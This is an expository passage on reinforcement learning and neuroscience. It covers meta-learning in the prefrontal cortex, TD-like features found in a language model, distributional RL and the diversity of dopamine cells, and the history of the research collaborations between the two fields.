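Wang and colleagues had already tried the two-step task in 2016. Their version favored planning more strongly than the one Daw and colleagues gave to people. Each first choice led to its usual screen 75% of the time. One screen gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better screen was picked at random for each round of play. They trained the network's weights with a model-free actor-critic method.

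With its weights frozen, the network repeated and switched its choices as a planner would. In the 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues compared the network's prediction errors with those of a model-based and a model-free learner, and only the model-based errors helped to explain the network's. This could account for the striatal signals that Daw and colleagues recorded, since a model-free training system would produce model-based errors if its predictions came from a network that had learned the task.

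It is less clear whether the network planned. Wang and colleagues acknowledged Akam and colleagues' objection that fixed responses can look like planning. The network could have stored a fixed response in its weights, such as "if pink is good, choose A", because the links between first choices and screens never changed during training.

This doubt does not affect the main result, because whether the network planned or relied on fixed responses, it was not using the slow model-free rule that had trained its weights.

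### Tests in animals

The theory predicts that blocking changes in prefrontal connections will prevent an animal from learning how to learn, but will have little effect on how an expert animal learns from one trial to the next. Silencing prefrontal activity, however, should impair the expert's trial-to-trial learning. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested both predictions in mice.

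The mice licked one of two spouts for water. One spout was more likely to hold water, and after 60 to 80 trials the probabilities changed without warning. Over several weeks the mice got better at following recent rewards. Hattori and colleagues altered neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, so that blue light would block an enzyme that connections between neurons need to grow stronger. The light left existing connections intact.

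Hattori and colleagues switched on the light for three seconds after every choice in five mice, through 30 training sessions. These mice started out much like five comparison mice but then fell behind, and they relied less on recent rewards. The researchers also trained five other mice to expert level without the light, then used it in every second session, where it made no detectable difference.

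To test the role of neural activity, the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex between choices on about 13% of trials in another set of expert mice. On those trials the mice almost stopped using recent rewards to choose and relied instead on a preference for one side that drifted slowly from day to day.

These results are the best evidence for the theory so far, but they leave a lot open:

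- Hattori and colleagues did not manipulate dopamine, so the experiments do not show that dopamine errors drive the slow changes in the orbitofrontal cortex.
- The light slowed learning but did not abolish it, and it blocked only one kind of change in connections. Faster changes of another kind, or changes in another region such as the striatum, could help experts learn from trial to trial.
- After a trial with the cortex silenced, the mice went back to using past rewards almost at once. If the record of those rewards existed only in orbitofrontal activity, silencing it should have erased the record. Some of it probably survived in other regions, which Hattori and colleagues also think are involved.

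The mice also differed from the artificial networks that Hattori and colleagues trained on the same task. Once a spout was loaded, it stayed loaded until the mouse licked it, so a spout became more likely to hold a reward the longer the mouse ignored it. The networks learned to exploit this by alternating between spouts, but the mice did not. Hattori and colleagues note that real neurons may not adjust their connections by the same rule as artificial networks.

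In the 2026 preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned a rule that conflicts with simple learning from reward. The rats foraged in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. At first, the chance of reward at each port stayed the same for long stretches. Then the researchers added the rule that the longer a rat stayed in a patch, the less likely it was to find food there. The patch refilled after the rat left for another.

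Over about a week, the rats learned to leave the best patch for a quick visit to a poorer one and then return. They often went back even when the poorer patch had just fed them. Sun and colleagues used the recorded activity to estimate how attractive it was for a rat to leave its current patch. Early in training, a reward made leaving less attractive, as in ordinary reward learning. Later, leaving became more attractive even after a reward, as if the rat expected the food to run out. In three of the four rats, the estimate also began to drop sharply when the rat entered a refilled patch, before the rat found out whether there was food.

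The prefrontal activity that reflected learning from reward changed as the rats learned the rule. But Sun and colleagues did not examine connections between neurons, so their results are consistent with the proposed slow loop but do not test it. The rats' behavior also fits the other possibility, that they learned an explicit model of the patches.

### TD-like signals in a language model

Language models also learn while their weights stay fixed. A model often does better on an unfamiliar task when its prompt contains several examples, which researchers call *in-context learning*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues asked whether Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses something like TD learning when the examples include rewards.

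One of their tasks was a simplified two-step task without chance transitions. The model chose left or right, arrived in one of two states, then chose again and received a reward. It played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with the whole history kept in its prompt. It did much better than chance, while a smaller version of Llama did not improve. Q-learning described the larger model's choices better than a learner that valued only immediate reward, and far better than a rule of repeating past choices.

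Demircan and colleagues then looked inside the model. A language model spreads each piece of information over many numbers, so they trained *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that re-express those numbers as a combination of a few active features. In one layer, they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learner. Picking the best match out of many features can exaggerate a correlation, but when they switched this feature off, the model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature that was least related to the error in the same layer did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

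In a second task, the model predicted the moves of a Q-learning program navigating a five-by-five grid. It predicted them better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. Switching off four TD-like features made its predictions much worse.

The third task had no rewards. The model read a long sequence of names generated by a random walk through a network of linked places, and predicted the next name. Its internal features matched the successor representation, which records how often later situations follow the present one, better than they matched a simple table of which place follows which. Errors that would train the successor representation had a correlation of 0.60 with the best feature, compared with 0.18 for surprise at the next name. Switching off the TD-like feature cut the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

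Demircan and colleagues consider the result surprising because Llama was trained only to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. They suggest that TD learning may help a model predict text by giving it a broader picture of a task. They cite earlier work by other researchers, who found TD methods in simpler transformers trained directly on reinforcement learning problems.

The evidence comes from one model, published in 2024, and from simple tasks. The researchers trained new autoencoders for each task, so nobody knows whether the same features are active when the model does other things. They also did not determine how the model computes the errors, and the match with Q-learning was imperfect. Developers now also train many models heavily by reward, and the 2024 results cannot show how that training affects these features.

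### The training rule and the learned procedure

The networks of 2016 were trained with a slow, model-free rule and learned fast procedures that exploited the structure of their tasks. According to Demircan and colleagues, Llama was trained to predict text and learned something like TD learning. So a researcher cannot infer a system's learned procedure from its training rule, or vice versa.

Demircan and colleagues describe their result as a "line of convergence" between language models and animals. The result gives some support to the third step of the argument from precedent, that brains and artificial learners share principles. If very different kinds of training lead to TD-like computation, TD learning may be a good solution to a common problem. But the result also makes TD signals weaker evidence that two systems learned in the same way, because Llama acquired them without dopamine-like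 training.

If Wang and colleagues are right about the prefrontal cortex, a complete account of dopamine would explain how experience shapes the procedure a person uses to learn and choose, but it would not describe that procedure. To predict what the person will do in a new situation, a brain-based value theorist would also need to know which tasks had shaped it. Even with only two slot machines, a network trained on linked pairs made worse choices when the pairs were unrelated, although the same rule had trained it to maximize the same kind of reward.

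## Distributional reinforcement learning and the spread of dopamine responses, 2017 to 2026

The networks that Wang and colleagues trained predicted only the average reward. In 2017 three other DeepMind researchers built a program that predicted the range of rewards an action might bring. In 2020 researchers from DeepMind and Harvard reported that dopamine neurons in mice seem to do something similar. The neurons differ from one another in the way this idea predicts, but researchers disagree about why.

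### Predicting more than the average

An average can be a poor description of the possible outcomes. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson give the example of a game character that jumps across a gap and either lands on the far side or falls in. If landing earns 10 points and falling earns 0, and each happens half the time, standard TD learning learns to predict 5 points, a score the jump never earns.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, modified DeepMind's deep Q-network to estimate, for each action, the probability of each of a fixed set of reward totals between −10 and 10. For example, it can put half the probability near 0 and half near 10. They chose its settings on five Atari games and tested it on 52 others.

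Predicting a spread can help even though the Atari emulator has no randomness of its own, because the games are still uncertain for the learner. Two different situations can look the same on the screen, the learner's policy keeps changing, and its predictions are only approximate.

Like the original network, the program usually took the action with the highest average predicted return, without using the spread. The large improvement on many games therefore came from better learning, not from a bolder or more cautious style of play. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that it helped to keep outcomes in which the player loses separate from those in which it survives. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), little theory explained the gains, and nearly all the evidence came from large neural networks, so it was unclear whether simpler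 tasks would show them too. The experiments on mice used very simple tasks.

In 2018 Dabney, Rowland, Bellemare and Munos reversed the method. Their network learned the totals that mark off fixed shares of the outcomes, such as the total that a quarter of outcomes fall below, instead of the probability of each fixed total. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues write in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020) that distributional methods can improve deep learning systems by a factor of two or more, partly because the networks learn better internal representations. The version they tested on Atari games had 200 predictors.

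### Optimistic and pessimistic predictors

The simplest distributional method is a small change to TD learning. The learner keeps many predictions for the same situation, and each predictor corrects itself at one rate when its error is positive and at another when its error is negative:

$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \alpha_i^{+}\,\delta_i$ if $\delta_i > 0$, and $V_i \leftarrow V_i + \alpha_i^{-}\,\delta_i$ otherwise

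Here $V_i$ is the prediction of predictor $i$, $\delta_i$ is its own error, and $\alpha_i^{+}$ and $\alpha_i^{-}$ are its two learning rates.

Suppose a bell leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing the other half. One predictor has a learning rate of 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones. If its prediction is 0.75, a reward gives an error of 0.25 and raises the prediction by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. A missing reward gives an error of −0.75 and lowers the prediction by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The two changes cancel on average, so the prediction stays near 0.75. A predictor with equal rates settles near 0.5, the true average, and one with the rates reversed settles near 0.25.

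If the bell led to a reward of exactly 0.5 every time, all three predictors would settle at 0.5. Standard TD learning predicts the same value for the gamble and the sure reward, but the three predictions together distinguish them.

More generally, if the chance of a reward of 1 is $p$, a predictor settles at

$V = \dfrac{p\,\alpha^{+}}{p\,\alpha^{+} + (1-p)\,\alpha^{-}}$

| Chance of reward | Rates 0.3 and 0.1 (optimistic) | Equal rates | Rates 0.1 and 0.3 (pessimistic) |
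|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

"Optimistic" here means predicting more than the average, but never more than 1, the largest reward available. Statisticians call the values where the predictors settle *expectiles*. If the predictors responded only to the direction of each error, not its size, they would settle on quantiles, as in the 2018 method.

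When rewards lie several steps ahead, updating each predictor also requires a prediction for the next situation. The method takes this prediction from the whole set of predictors, so each one learns about the full range of what may follow.

### Dopamine cells that disagree

Dabney and colleagues looked for such predictors in recordings that Harvard researchers had first published in 2015. The recordings came from dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area of mice. In one task, a mouse received 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 microliters of water, chosen at random. If every cell compared the water with the same average, they would all fire below their resting rate for small drops and above it for large ones, switching at about the same size. Dabney and colleagues use the term *reversal point* for the drop size at which a cell switches.

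The reversal points of the 40 cells, from six mice, varied widely. Some cells reversed between the two smallest drops and others between the two largest. When the drop was 5 microliters, 13 cells fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 significantly below it. To check whether this variation was noise, Dabney and colleagues estimated each cell's reversal point separately from two random halves of the trials, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.58. Responses also differed within one mouse. Of the 16 cells in the animal with the most recordings, six increased their firing in response to 5 microliters and five decreased it.

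If the two learning rates cause the differences, the most optimistic cells should also react most strongly to good surprises. Dabney and colleagues measured how steeply each cell's firing rose above its reversal point and fell below it. Cells with steeper responses on the positive side did have higher reversal points, and this held within the best-recorded mouse.

In a second task, different odors signaled to five other mice a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. In the table, the equal-rate predictor's value for the 50% chance lies halfway between its values for the other two, while the optimistic predictor's lies about 70% of the way up and the pessimistic predictor's about 30%. If all dopamine cells learned alike, their responses to the 50% odor would all fall at the same point between their responses to the other two odors. Instead, 10 of 31 cells were significantly optimistic and nine significantly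 pessimistic, when chance would have produced about three such cells in total. Nearby cells that release the inhibitory chemical GABA, which probably supply the dopamine cells with their predictions, varied in the same way.

Dabney and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the cells' responses. They treated each cell's reversal point and asymmetry as one expectile, then searched for the reward distribution that best fitted all 40 cells. The result had several peaks, much like the real distribution. The same procedure failed on simulated cells that had all learned the average reward.

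Evidence for such differences had been available for years. One of the earliest studies of dopamine and reward probability, from 2003, mentioned them only in a footnote, and researchers who averaged over many cells could not see them. Dabney and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Most of the cells came from different sessions, so a cell might have looked optimistic because the mouse was thirsty or eager. But how much a mouse licked in anticipation did not predict whether the cell was optimistic.

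Dabney and colleagues measured how strongly cells responded to good and bad surprises, but their explanation also requires that these surprises change predictions by different amounts, which the firing alone does not show. If the synapses that receive dopamine corrected for a cell's unequal responses, the prediction would still settle on the average reward. The researchers also excluded the first 200 milliseconds after each reward, because during that time cells fired more for rewards of every size.

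### Learning rates in monkey cortex

In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) tested the missing step in monkeys, although not in dopamine cells. They first analyzed recordings from two macaques choosing between pictures with different chances of reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, the activity of 41 neurons resembled reward prediction errors. Reversal points differed consistently between these neurons, and a neuron that was optimistic with one set of pictures tended to be optimistic with another, so its optimism did not depend on what the pictures looked like. As in the mice, the more optimistic neurons responded relatively more to good surprises.

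In a second experiment, the values of four cues changed every five to nine trials, so the monkeys had to keep learning. An optimistic neuron should raise its prediction sharply after a good surprise, and so respond much less to a second one, but it should change its prediction only a little after a bad surprise. Muller and colleagues fitted four models to 94 neurons, with or without separate learning rates for good and bad surprises and with or without lopsided firing. The model with both features fitted best. Neurons with more lopsided learning also tended to have more lopsided firing, though the correlation was moderate (0.37).

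Muller and colleagues found no clear evidence of this kind in two other parts of prefrontal cortex, where fewer neurons had responses resembling prediction errors. They suggest that the small number may explain the result, and do not conclude that the code is absent there. Kurth-Nelson was an author of both this study and the one on mice.

### Mean and spread in the striatum

Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, asked whether the striatum stores information about the spread of rewards as well as the average. Their mice learned six odors. Two led to no water, two always led to 4 microliters, and two led to either 2 or 6 microliters with equal probability. The four rewarded odors had the same average reward, and the mice licked equally in response to them.

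The researchers recorded from nearly 14,000 striatal neurons in 12 mice. In the second before the water arrived, the neurons' overall activity differed more between an odor with a fixed payoff and one with a variable payoff than between two odors with the same payoffs. A program trained to tell one fixed odor from one variable odor using this activity also did better than chance on the other pair, so the activity reflected the spread of rewards as well as the smells.

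In five mice, Lowet and colleagues destroyed many of the dopamine fibers on one side of the brain before training. Neurons on that side distinguished the fixed and variable odors less clearly, but they still distinguished odors that led to water from odors that did not. This is good evidence that the striatum needs dopamine to learn about spread, but it fits less well with the older theory that dopamine teaches the average. Lowet and colleagues suggest that some dopamine neurons may have survived, that the average may have reached the damaged side from elsewhere in the brain, or, more radically, that the brain may be able to learn averages without dopamine.

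They also proposed how the striatum might separate good and bad prospects. Most of its neurons carry either D1 or D2 dopamine receptors. Dopamine strengthens the inputs of D1 neurons mainly after positive errors and those of D2 neurons mainly after negative errors, so D1 neurons should learn like the optimistic predictor and D2 neurons like the pessimistic one. With the learning rates in the example, the optimistic predictor would settle at 5 microliters for a variable odor and the pessimistic one at 3, while both would settle at 4 for a fixed odor. In D1 neurons, responses to a variable odor should therefore differ more from responses to an odor without water than responses to a fixed odor do. In D2 neurons, they should differ less. Imaging of both kinds of neuron showed this pattern. When the researchers excited or silenced either kind just before the water was due, the mice's licking changed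 much as the model predicted.

This arrangement could also solve a wiring problem. An optimistic dopamine cell has to both receive optimistic predictions and train them. Lowet and colleagues suggest that separate loops through the D1 and D2 neurons could keep the signals apart, but leave the anatomy to future studies. The wiring may be more complicated, because Matias (2025) attributes the distributional signal to dopamine neurons whose fibers reach widely (*Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum*).

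### When and how much

A predicted value also combines a reward's size with its delay. In a doctoral thesis, Sousa (2024) proposed a learner that predicts the two together, representing which amounts may come and when. For example, two predictors with discount factors γ of 0.9 and 0.5 assign values of 0.81 and 0.25 to a reward of 1 two steps away, and 0.81 and 0.45 to a reward of 0.9 one step away. The first predictor's value is the same for both rewards, but the second's differs, so the pair of values distinguishes them. In Sousa's model, the code also adapts to the rewards the environment usually offers.

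*Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones*, a Neuroscience News report on a 2025 study, says that some dopamine neurons specialize in immediate rewards and others in delayed ones, and that some are optimistic and others cautious. An animal with such a map could reconsider its choices when it became hungrier or had less time, without relearning everything. A single predicted value would not allow this, because it combines the amount of a reward and its delay into one number.

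### Other reasons why cells might differ

All of these studies began with the distributional idea and found patterns that fit it, but other researchers have shown that some of the same patterns could arise in other ways.

**Curved responses to reward.** The brain does not respond to reward in a straight line. The difference between 10 and 20 drops matters less than the difference between 1 and 11. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, assumed that each cell converts a reward $R$ into

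$U(R) = \dfrac{R^{n}}{\sigma^{n} + R^{n}}$

before it computes an error. With $n = 2$, this is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply around σ (sigma) and then levels off. The cells differ only in σ, and each has a single learning rate for good and bad surprises.

If the seven drop sizes from the mouse experiment are equally likely, a cell with σ = 2 learns an average $U$ of 0.53, which is its response to a drop of about 2.1 microliters. A cell with σ = 20 learns an average of 0.11, its response to a drop of about 7.1 microliters. So the first cell looks pessimistic and the second optimistic, although both have learned an ordinary average. Their responses to smaller and larger drops are also unequal. If the reference point is 5 microliters, the first cell responds about three and a half times as strongly to a drop 2.5 microliters smaller as to one 2.5 microliters larger. The second responds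 about one and a half times as strongly to the larger drop as to the smaller one.

In Louie's simulations, a population of such cells reproduced the varied reversal points and their link with lopsided firing, and the reward distribution could be recovered from the cells. Louie offers this as a mechanism for distributional learning, but it challenges the claim that the cells must learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. Louie shows that a researcher who assumed the cells' responses were linear would find two learning rates where there was only one. Muller and colleagues' second experiment bears on this objection because it tracked how predictions changed from trial to trial, but it recorded neurons in the cortex.

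Firing uses energy, so a group of neurons should report rewards as precisely as it can with a limited number of impulses. In *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024) calculated which set of S-shaped response curves would do this best. In that set, the neurons cover the whole range of likely rewards, which by itself gives them different reversal points. Neurons that respond mainly to large rewards fire less often, so they can have higher peak rates. The responses are also lopsided, because a cell tuned to small rewards has a resting rate near the top of its range, so its firing can fall further than it can rise. The opposite is true for a cell tuned to large rewards.

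They tested this on the same mouse recordings. Cells with higher thresholds had higher peak rates (correlation 0.64) and shallower curves (−0.55), which the basic distributional theory does not predict. Their model also covered an experiment in which two monkeys received rewards from two distributions with the same average, one concentrated around the middle sizes. In 31 of 40 neurons, responses were steeper for the concentrated distribution, as an efficient code requires.

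The two theories are more alike than they seem. Schütt and colleagues found that a learning rule that puts the neurons in the right places is almost the same as the distributional rule, and they propose further rules for peak rate and steepness. The theories still differ on what the diversity is for. In the distributional theory it lets the brain predict a range of rewards, while in the other it lets the brain report the reward that has just arrived. Both theories fit the central findings of the 2020 analysis, so the 2015 mouse recordings can't show which is right.

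Some differences between dopamine neurons have nothing to do with uncertain rewards. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) recorded from 52 dopamine neurons while mice heard a tone that always led to the same reward after the same delay. They used each neuron's location and proteins to estimate which part of the striatum it projected to. The neurons that probably project to the outer parts of the striatum fired strongly at the reward, although the mice fully expected it, while those that probably project to the inner part of the dorsal striatum did not. Many neurons also responded to licking or other movements.

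Avvisati and colleagues fitted a distributional TD model to these groups and concluded that the neurons projecting to inner regions could support accurate predictions, while those projecting to outer regions underestimate reward. But when a reward never varies, optimistic and pessimistic predictors reach the same value, as in the worked example, and neither then produces an error. Different learning rates alone therefore cannot explain why a fully trained cell keeps responding to a fully predicted reward.

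Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, offer another explanation, in which stored predictions fade at different speeds in different parts of the striatum. Even slow fading can leave a lasting prediction error. In one of their settings, a trial has five steps, the learning rate is 0.15, and each prediction loses 1% at every step. The prediction just before a reward of 1 then settles at about 0.74, leaving an error of about a quarter of the reward however long training continues. Kato and Morita use differences in fading speed to explain why some regions show steady dopamine signals for predictable rewards, and why the distributional pattern is stronger in some places than others. They acknowledge that they found no direct demonstration of this fading in the connections that store predicted values.

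In one of their two distributional models, the D1 and D2 neurons also receive a single shared error but learn from it at different rates. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* describes an earlier model in which the D1 and D2 pathways together learn the mean and spread of reward. So Lowet and colleagues' finding that the striatum encodes the spread of reward does not by itself require optimistic and pessimistic dopamine cells. They reply that, among the distributional models they compared, only their own and a close relative predicted all the patterns in their recordings.

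Dabney and colleagues proposed an experiment that would better distinguish these accounts. If researchers excited only the optimistic dopamine cells during learning, the animal should learn a distorted range of rewards, and its choices between safe and risky options should change. Lowet and colleagues manipulated D1 and D2 neurons after the mice had learned, which tested how the brain uses its predictions but not how it acquires them.

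The second step in the argument from precedent depends on how these disputes are resolved. There is strong evidence that dopamine cells vary in a consistent way, good evidence that the striatum represents the spread of rewards, and weaker evidence that the brain learns this spread by the method DeepMind used. If the need to save impulses produces similar response curves, the resemblance may reflect how neurons work in general more than a shared way of learning from reward.

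### What went back to AI

The mouse result came after the algorithms and gave engineers no new method. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, follows this order, recommending distributional methods for their results on Atari and then adding that experiments on mice found a correspondence with dopamine.

Brain research has produced ideas that engineers could try, including separate optimistic and pessimistic pathways, response curves that adjust to the rewards on offer, and maps of when rewards will come. Lowet and colleagues and Schütt and colleagues judged their models mainly by how well they matched neurons and behavior. A good match does not show that the models would improve an artificial learner.

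AI researchers had proposed that distributional learning helps a network mainly by improving its internal representations. If so, a brain without it should represent the world less clearly. Lowet and colleagues also found that, in mice, the side of the brain that had lost dopamine distinguished individual odors less well. This fits the proposal, but losing dopamine does more than remove information about spread, so one of its other effects may be the cause.

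Neither field has settled how a learner should choose once it knows the whole spread of possible rewards. Bellemare and colleagues' program chose by the average and left other ways of choosing to future work, and Lowet and colleagues still list the step from a range of rewards to a single choice as an open question. Suppose a learner has to choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1. If it uses the average, it is indifferent. If it follows its optimistic predictor it gambles, and if it follows its pessimistic one it takes the sure reward, even though the rewards, the experience and the learning rule are the same in all three cases.

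## The institutions and people that made the exchange possible

DeepMind's researchers looked for optimistic and pessimistic dopamine cells in recordings that a Harvard laboratory had already made from mice. Theorists in the 1990s likewise used recordings that Wolfram Schultz had already made in monkeys. Both exchanges required someone who knew about one field's algorithm and the other field's data.

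People can miss such a connection for decades. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned by moving its score for one position towards its score for a later one. The mathematician Richard Bellman used the same operation that decade in dynamic programming, which finds the best series of decisions by working backward from the end. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes that he knows of no publication in which either man cites the other. He thinks the most likely reason is that early AI researchers had too little contact with control engineers.

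### Klopf, the Air Force and Massachusetts

Sutton and Barto began working together because of an unusual theory about neurons by A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the U.S. Air Force. He published it in 1972 as an Air Force report, *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*. Klopf thought living things try to push certain internal quantities as high as possible, and that each neuron does this for itself. Many biologists thought instead that living things aim for balance, for example by keeping their temperature within a safe range. In Klopf's theory, a neuron would strengthen the connections that had led it to fire just before something good happened to it, and weaken those that had led it to fire just before something bad.

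In 1977 the Air Force gave the University of Massachusetts at Amherst a three-year contract to find out whether the idea had merit. The three professors in charge had founded a center there that combined neuroscience and AI. They hired Barto as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton joined later as a graduate student.

Barto recalls that they had to decide whether Klopf's ideas were new and worth pursuing. They read the early literature on machine learning and were surprised to find that hardly anyone was studying learning by trial and error. Many researchers thought they were, but their programs were given the right answer after each attempt and corrected the difference, whereas a trial-and-error learner is never given the right answer. One team had simulated trial-and-error learning in 1954, but its next paper was about pattern recognition, which does not require it.

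The Air Force hoped for machines that could understand images and speech, but Barto and Sutton's final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (1981), described much more modest work. They had written simulation software, tested many learning rules, built a few small networks, and compared their own model of conditioning with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. One of the professors wrote in the foreword that much of the work was exploratory and that building systems for vision or speech "remains for the future".

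The Air Force kept funding research, including experiments at the University of California, Irvine, on single cells in slices of rat brain, for which Stein and Belluzzi (1984) thank Klopf in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Intelligence*. When Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented a paper on Q-learning to control engineers, Barto still had Air Force money, along with a grant from the National Science Foundation. Sutton had moved to the research laboratories of GTE, a telephone company.

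Barto (1995) traces the work on TD learning back to this project, which the Air Force funded to test Klopf's hypothesis. But the dopamine findings do not confirm that hypothesis. In 2018 other researchers triggered dopamine whenever chosen groups of neurons in mice produced a particular pattern of activity, and the pattern became more frequent. Barto thinks this makes Klopf's idea more plausible, but he notes that there are other explanations, and the idea remains unproven.

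### Sejnowski's laboratory

Schultz was interested in Parkinson's disease and expected dopamine neurons to fire when a monkey moved its arm. *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error* (Gadye, 2021) reports that the neurons fired instead when a rubber band snapped open the door of the food box. "We didn't have the right concept for it," Schultz told Gadye. Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist at Cambridge, pointed him to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which explained why an expected reward produced no response but did not explain the timing of the neurons' responses.

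Schultz was open to mathematical theories. In his autobiography for the Society for Neuroscience, *Wolfram Schultz* (2022), he recalls enrolling in mathematics as a medical student because he thought the brain was too complex to understand without it. But the missing theory came from people in Terrence Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California.

In his *Dorcas Cummings Lecture*, Montague (2018) describes how he came to work with Peter Dayan in Sejnowski's laboratory. He says he arrived in 1990, though his CV (Montague, 2026) gives 1991. Montague had a degree in mathematics and a doctorate in biophysics. Dayan had also studied mathematics, and had worked with Christopher Watkins on a proof that Q-learning finds the right predicted values. The laboratory had money from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of medical research.

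In the laboratory, Montague and Dayan encountered a problem about anatomy. Some small clusters of cells deep in the brain, including the dopamine neurons, send fibers almost everywhere in it, and nobody knew what information they carried. Montague had been thinking about a 1984 experiment on sea snails. Under the usual theory, Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active together. In the snail, this joint activity was neither necessary nor sufficient. For the connection to strengthen, the sending cell's activity had to coincide with a signal from a third cell.

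Dayan and others in the laboratory taught Montague about Q-learning, and they realized that the third signal could be a prediction error sent out by one of these widely spreading systems. They published an early version of the idea at a machine-learning conference in 1993, in *Using Aperiodic Reinforcement for Directed Self-Organization During Development*, a paper about how developing brains wire themselves.

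### Seven rejections

In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013), Montague recalls that the paper applying the idea to Schultz's monkeys was rejected seven times before the *Journal of Neuroscience* published it in 1996. He does not say who rejected it or why.

Most of the delay seems to have come before the manuscript reached the journal, which received it on August 21, 1995, and accepted it on December 6 after one revision. By then the theorists had already published a related model of how honeybees choose flowers in *Nature*. Sejnowski had stayed at the Salk Institute, while the others had taken jobs in Texas and Massachusetts. Montague and colleagues thank the U.S. National Institute of Mental Health, a center at Baylor College of Medicine, a British research council and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. With several funders and other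 publications, they could keep resubmitting.

The reviewers may have had good reasons to doubt the model. It used published data, and its assumption about how the brain keeps track of time had little support. Montague himself says that "somehow we tripped and guessed a basically correct setting". In his view, nobody properly tested the theory quantitatively until Hannah Bayer and Paul Glimcher did in 2005, and he was relieved to learn that he had not been wasting his time.

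Montague thinks the paper eventually did well because computer scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists all had a stake in it. That may also explain why it was hard to publish, since few reviewers in the early 1990s could judge all of it.

### London, Shanghai and Harvard

Dayan then worked in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, before moving to MIT. According to a biography from the Allen Institute, he was a founding member of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London and ran it for 15 years. The unit opened in 1998 with Hinton as its first director, and its researchers work on both the brain and machine learning. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, created by David Sainsbury, funds it.

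Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met there, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis had a doctorate in neuroscience. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind built up a neuroscience team under Matthew Botvinick, the senior author of the 2018 theory of prefrontal cortex.

Meetings also brought the fields together. In 2003 the Swartz Foundation, which supports theoretical neuroscience, held a workshop that opened at the Salk Institute with talks by Schultz, Dayan and Glimcher. According to the foundation's *Workshop Report*, several students thought the workshop had a major impact on their choice of career. Since 2013 the Multidisciplinary Conference on Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making (RLDM) has brought AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists together every two or three years. In a paper prepared for the 2019 meeting, Shizgal (2019) reexamined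 how the 1996 model treats animals that work for electrical stimulation of their dopamine fibers.

The 2020 study of dopamine cells also began with a meeting. In Harvard Gazette's *Beyond Pavlov*, Clara Starkweather, then a doctoral student in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, recalls that Uchida encouraged her to take a summer course in computational neuroscience at NYU Shanghai, where she met Botvinick. His group later asked to test some of its new theories on data she had collected from mice, and the two groups began to work together.

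The analysis could begin without years of new experiments because, as Uchida said, "We actually had the relevant data." It helped that Starkweather could follow both groups' work, a skill that courses like the one in Shanghai are meant to teach.

### What the two episodes have in common

In both cases, the two fields could use the same mathematics. Montague could apply Q-learning to biology with little translation because its error term was already a single number that could go up or down, like a neuron's firing rate. The distributional theory gave a formula for each predictor, so the DeepMind researchers could calculate which drop sizes should leave a cell's firing unchanged. Samuel and Bellman also had mathematics in common, but nobody brought them together.

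The data also already existed, and they could have contradicted the theories. It would have counted against them if Schultz's neurons had kept firing at an expected reward, or if all the Harvard cells had reversed at the same drop size. Nobody had collected the data to support the theories, but old data may not distinguish a theory from its rivals. Schütt and colleagues, for example, later fitted their own theory to the same mouse recordings.

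Long-term funding mattered more in the first episode. Twenty years passed between the Air Force contract and the 1997 article in *Science*, and reinforcement learning was on the margins of AI for most of that time. Barto recalls working on it despite "skeptics and naysayers". The DeepMind study took only a few years to go from algorithm to result, but Google was paying its researchers to work on neuroscience, and public and charitable money had funded much of the earlier work the study relied on.

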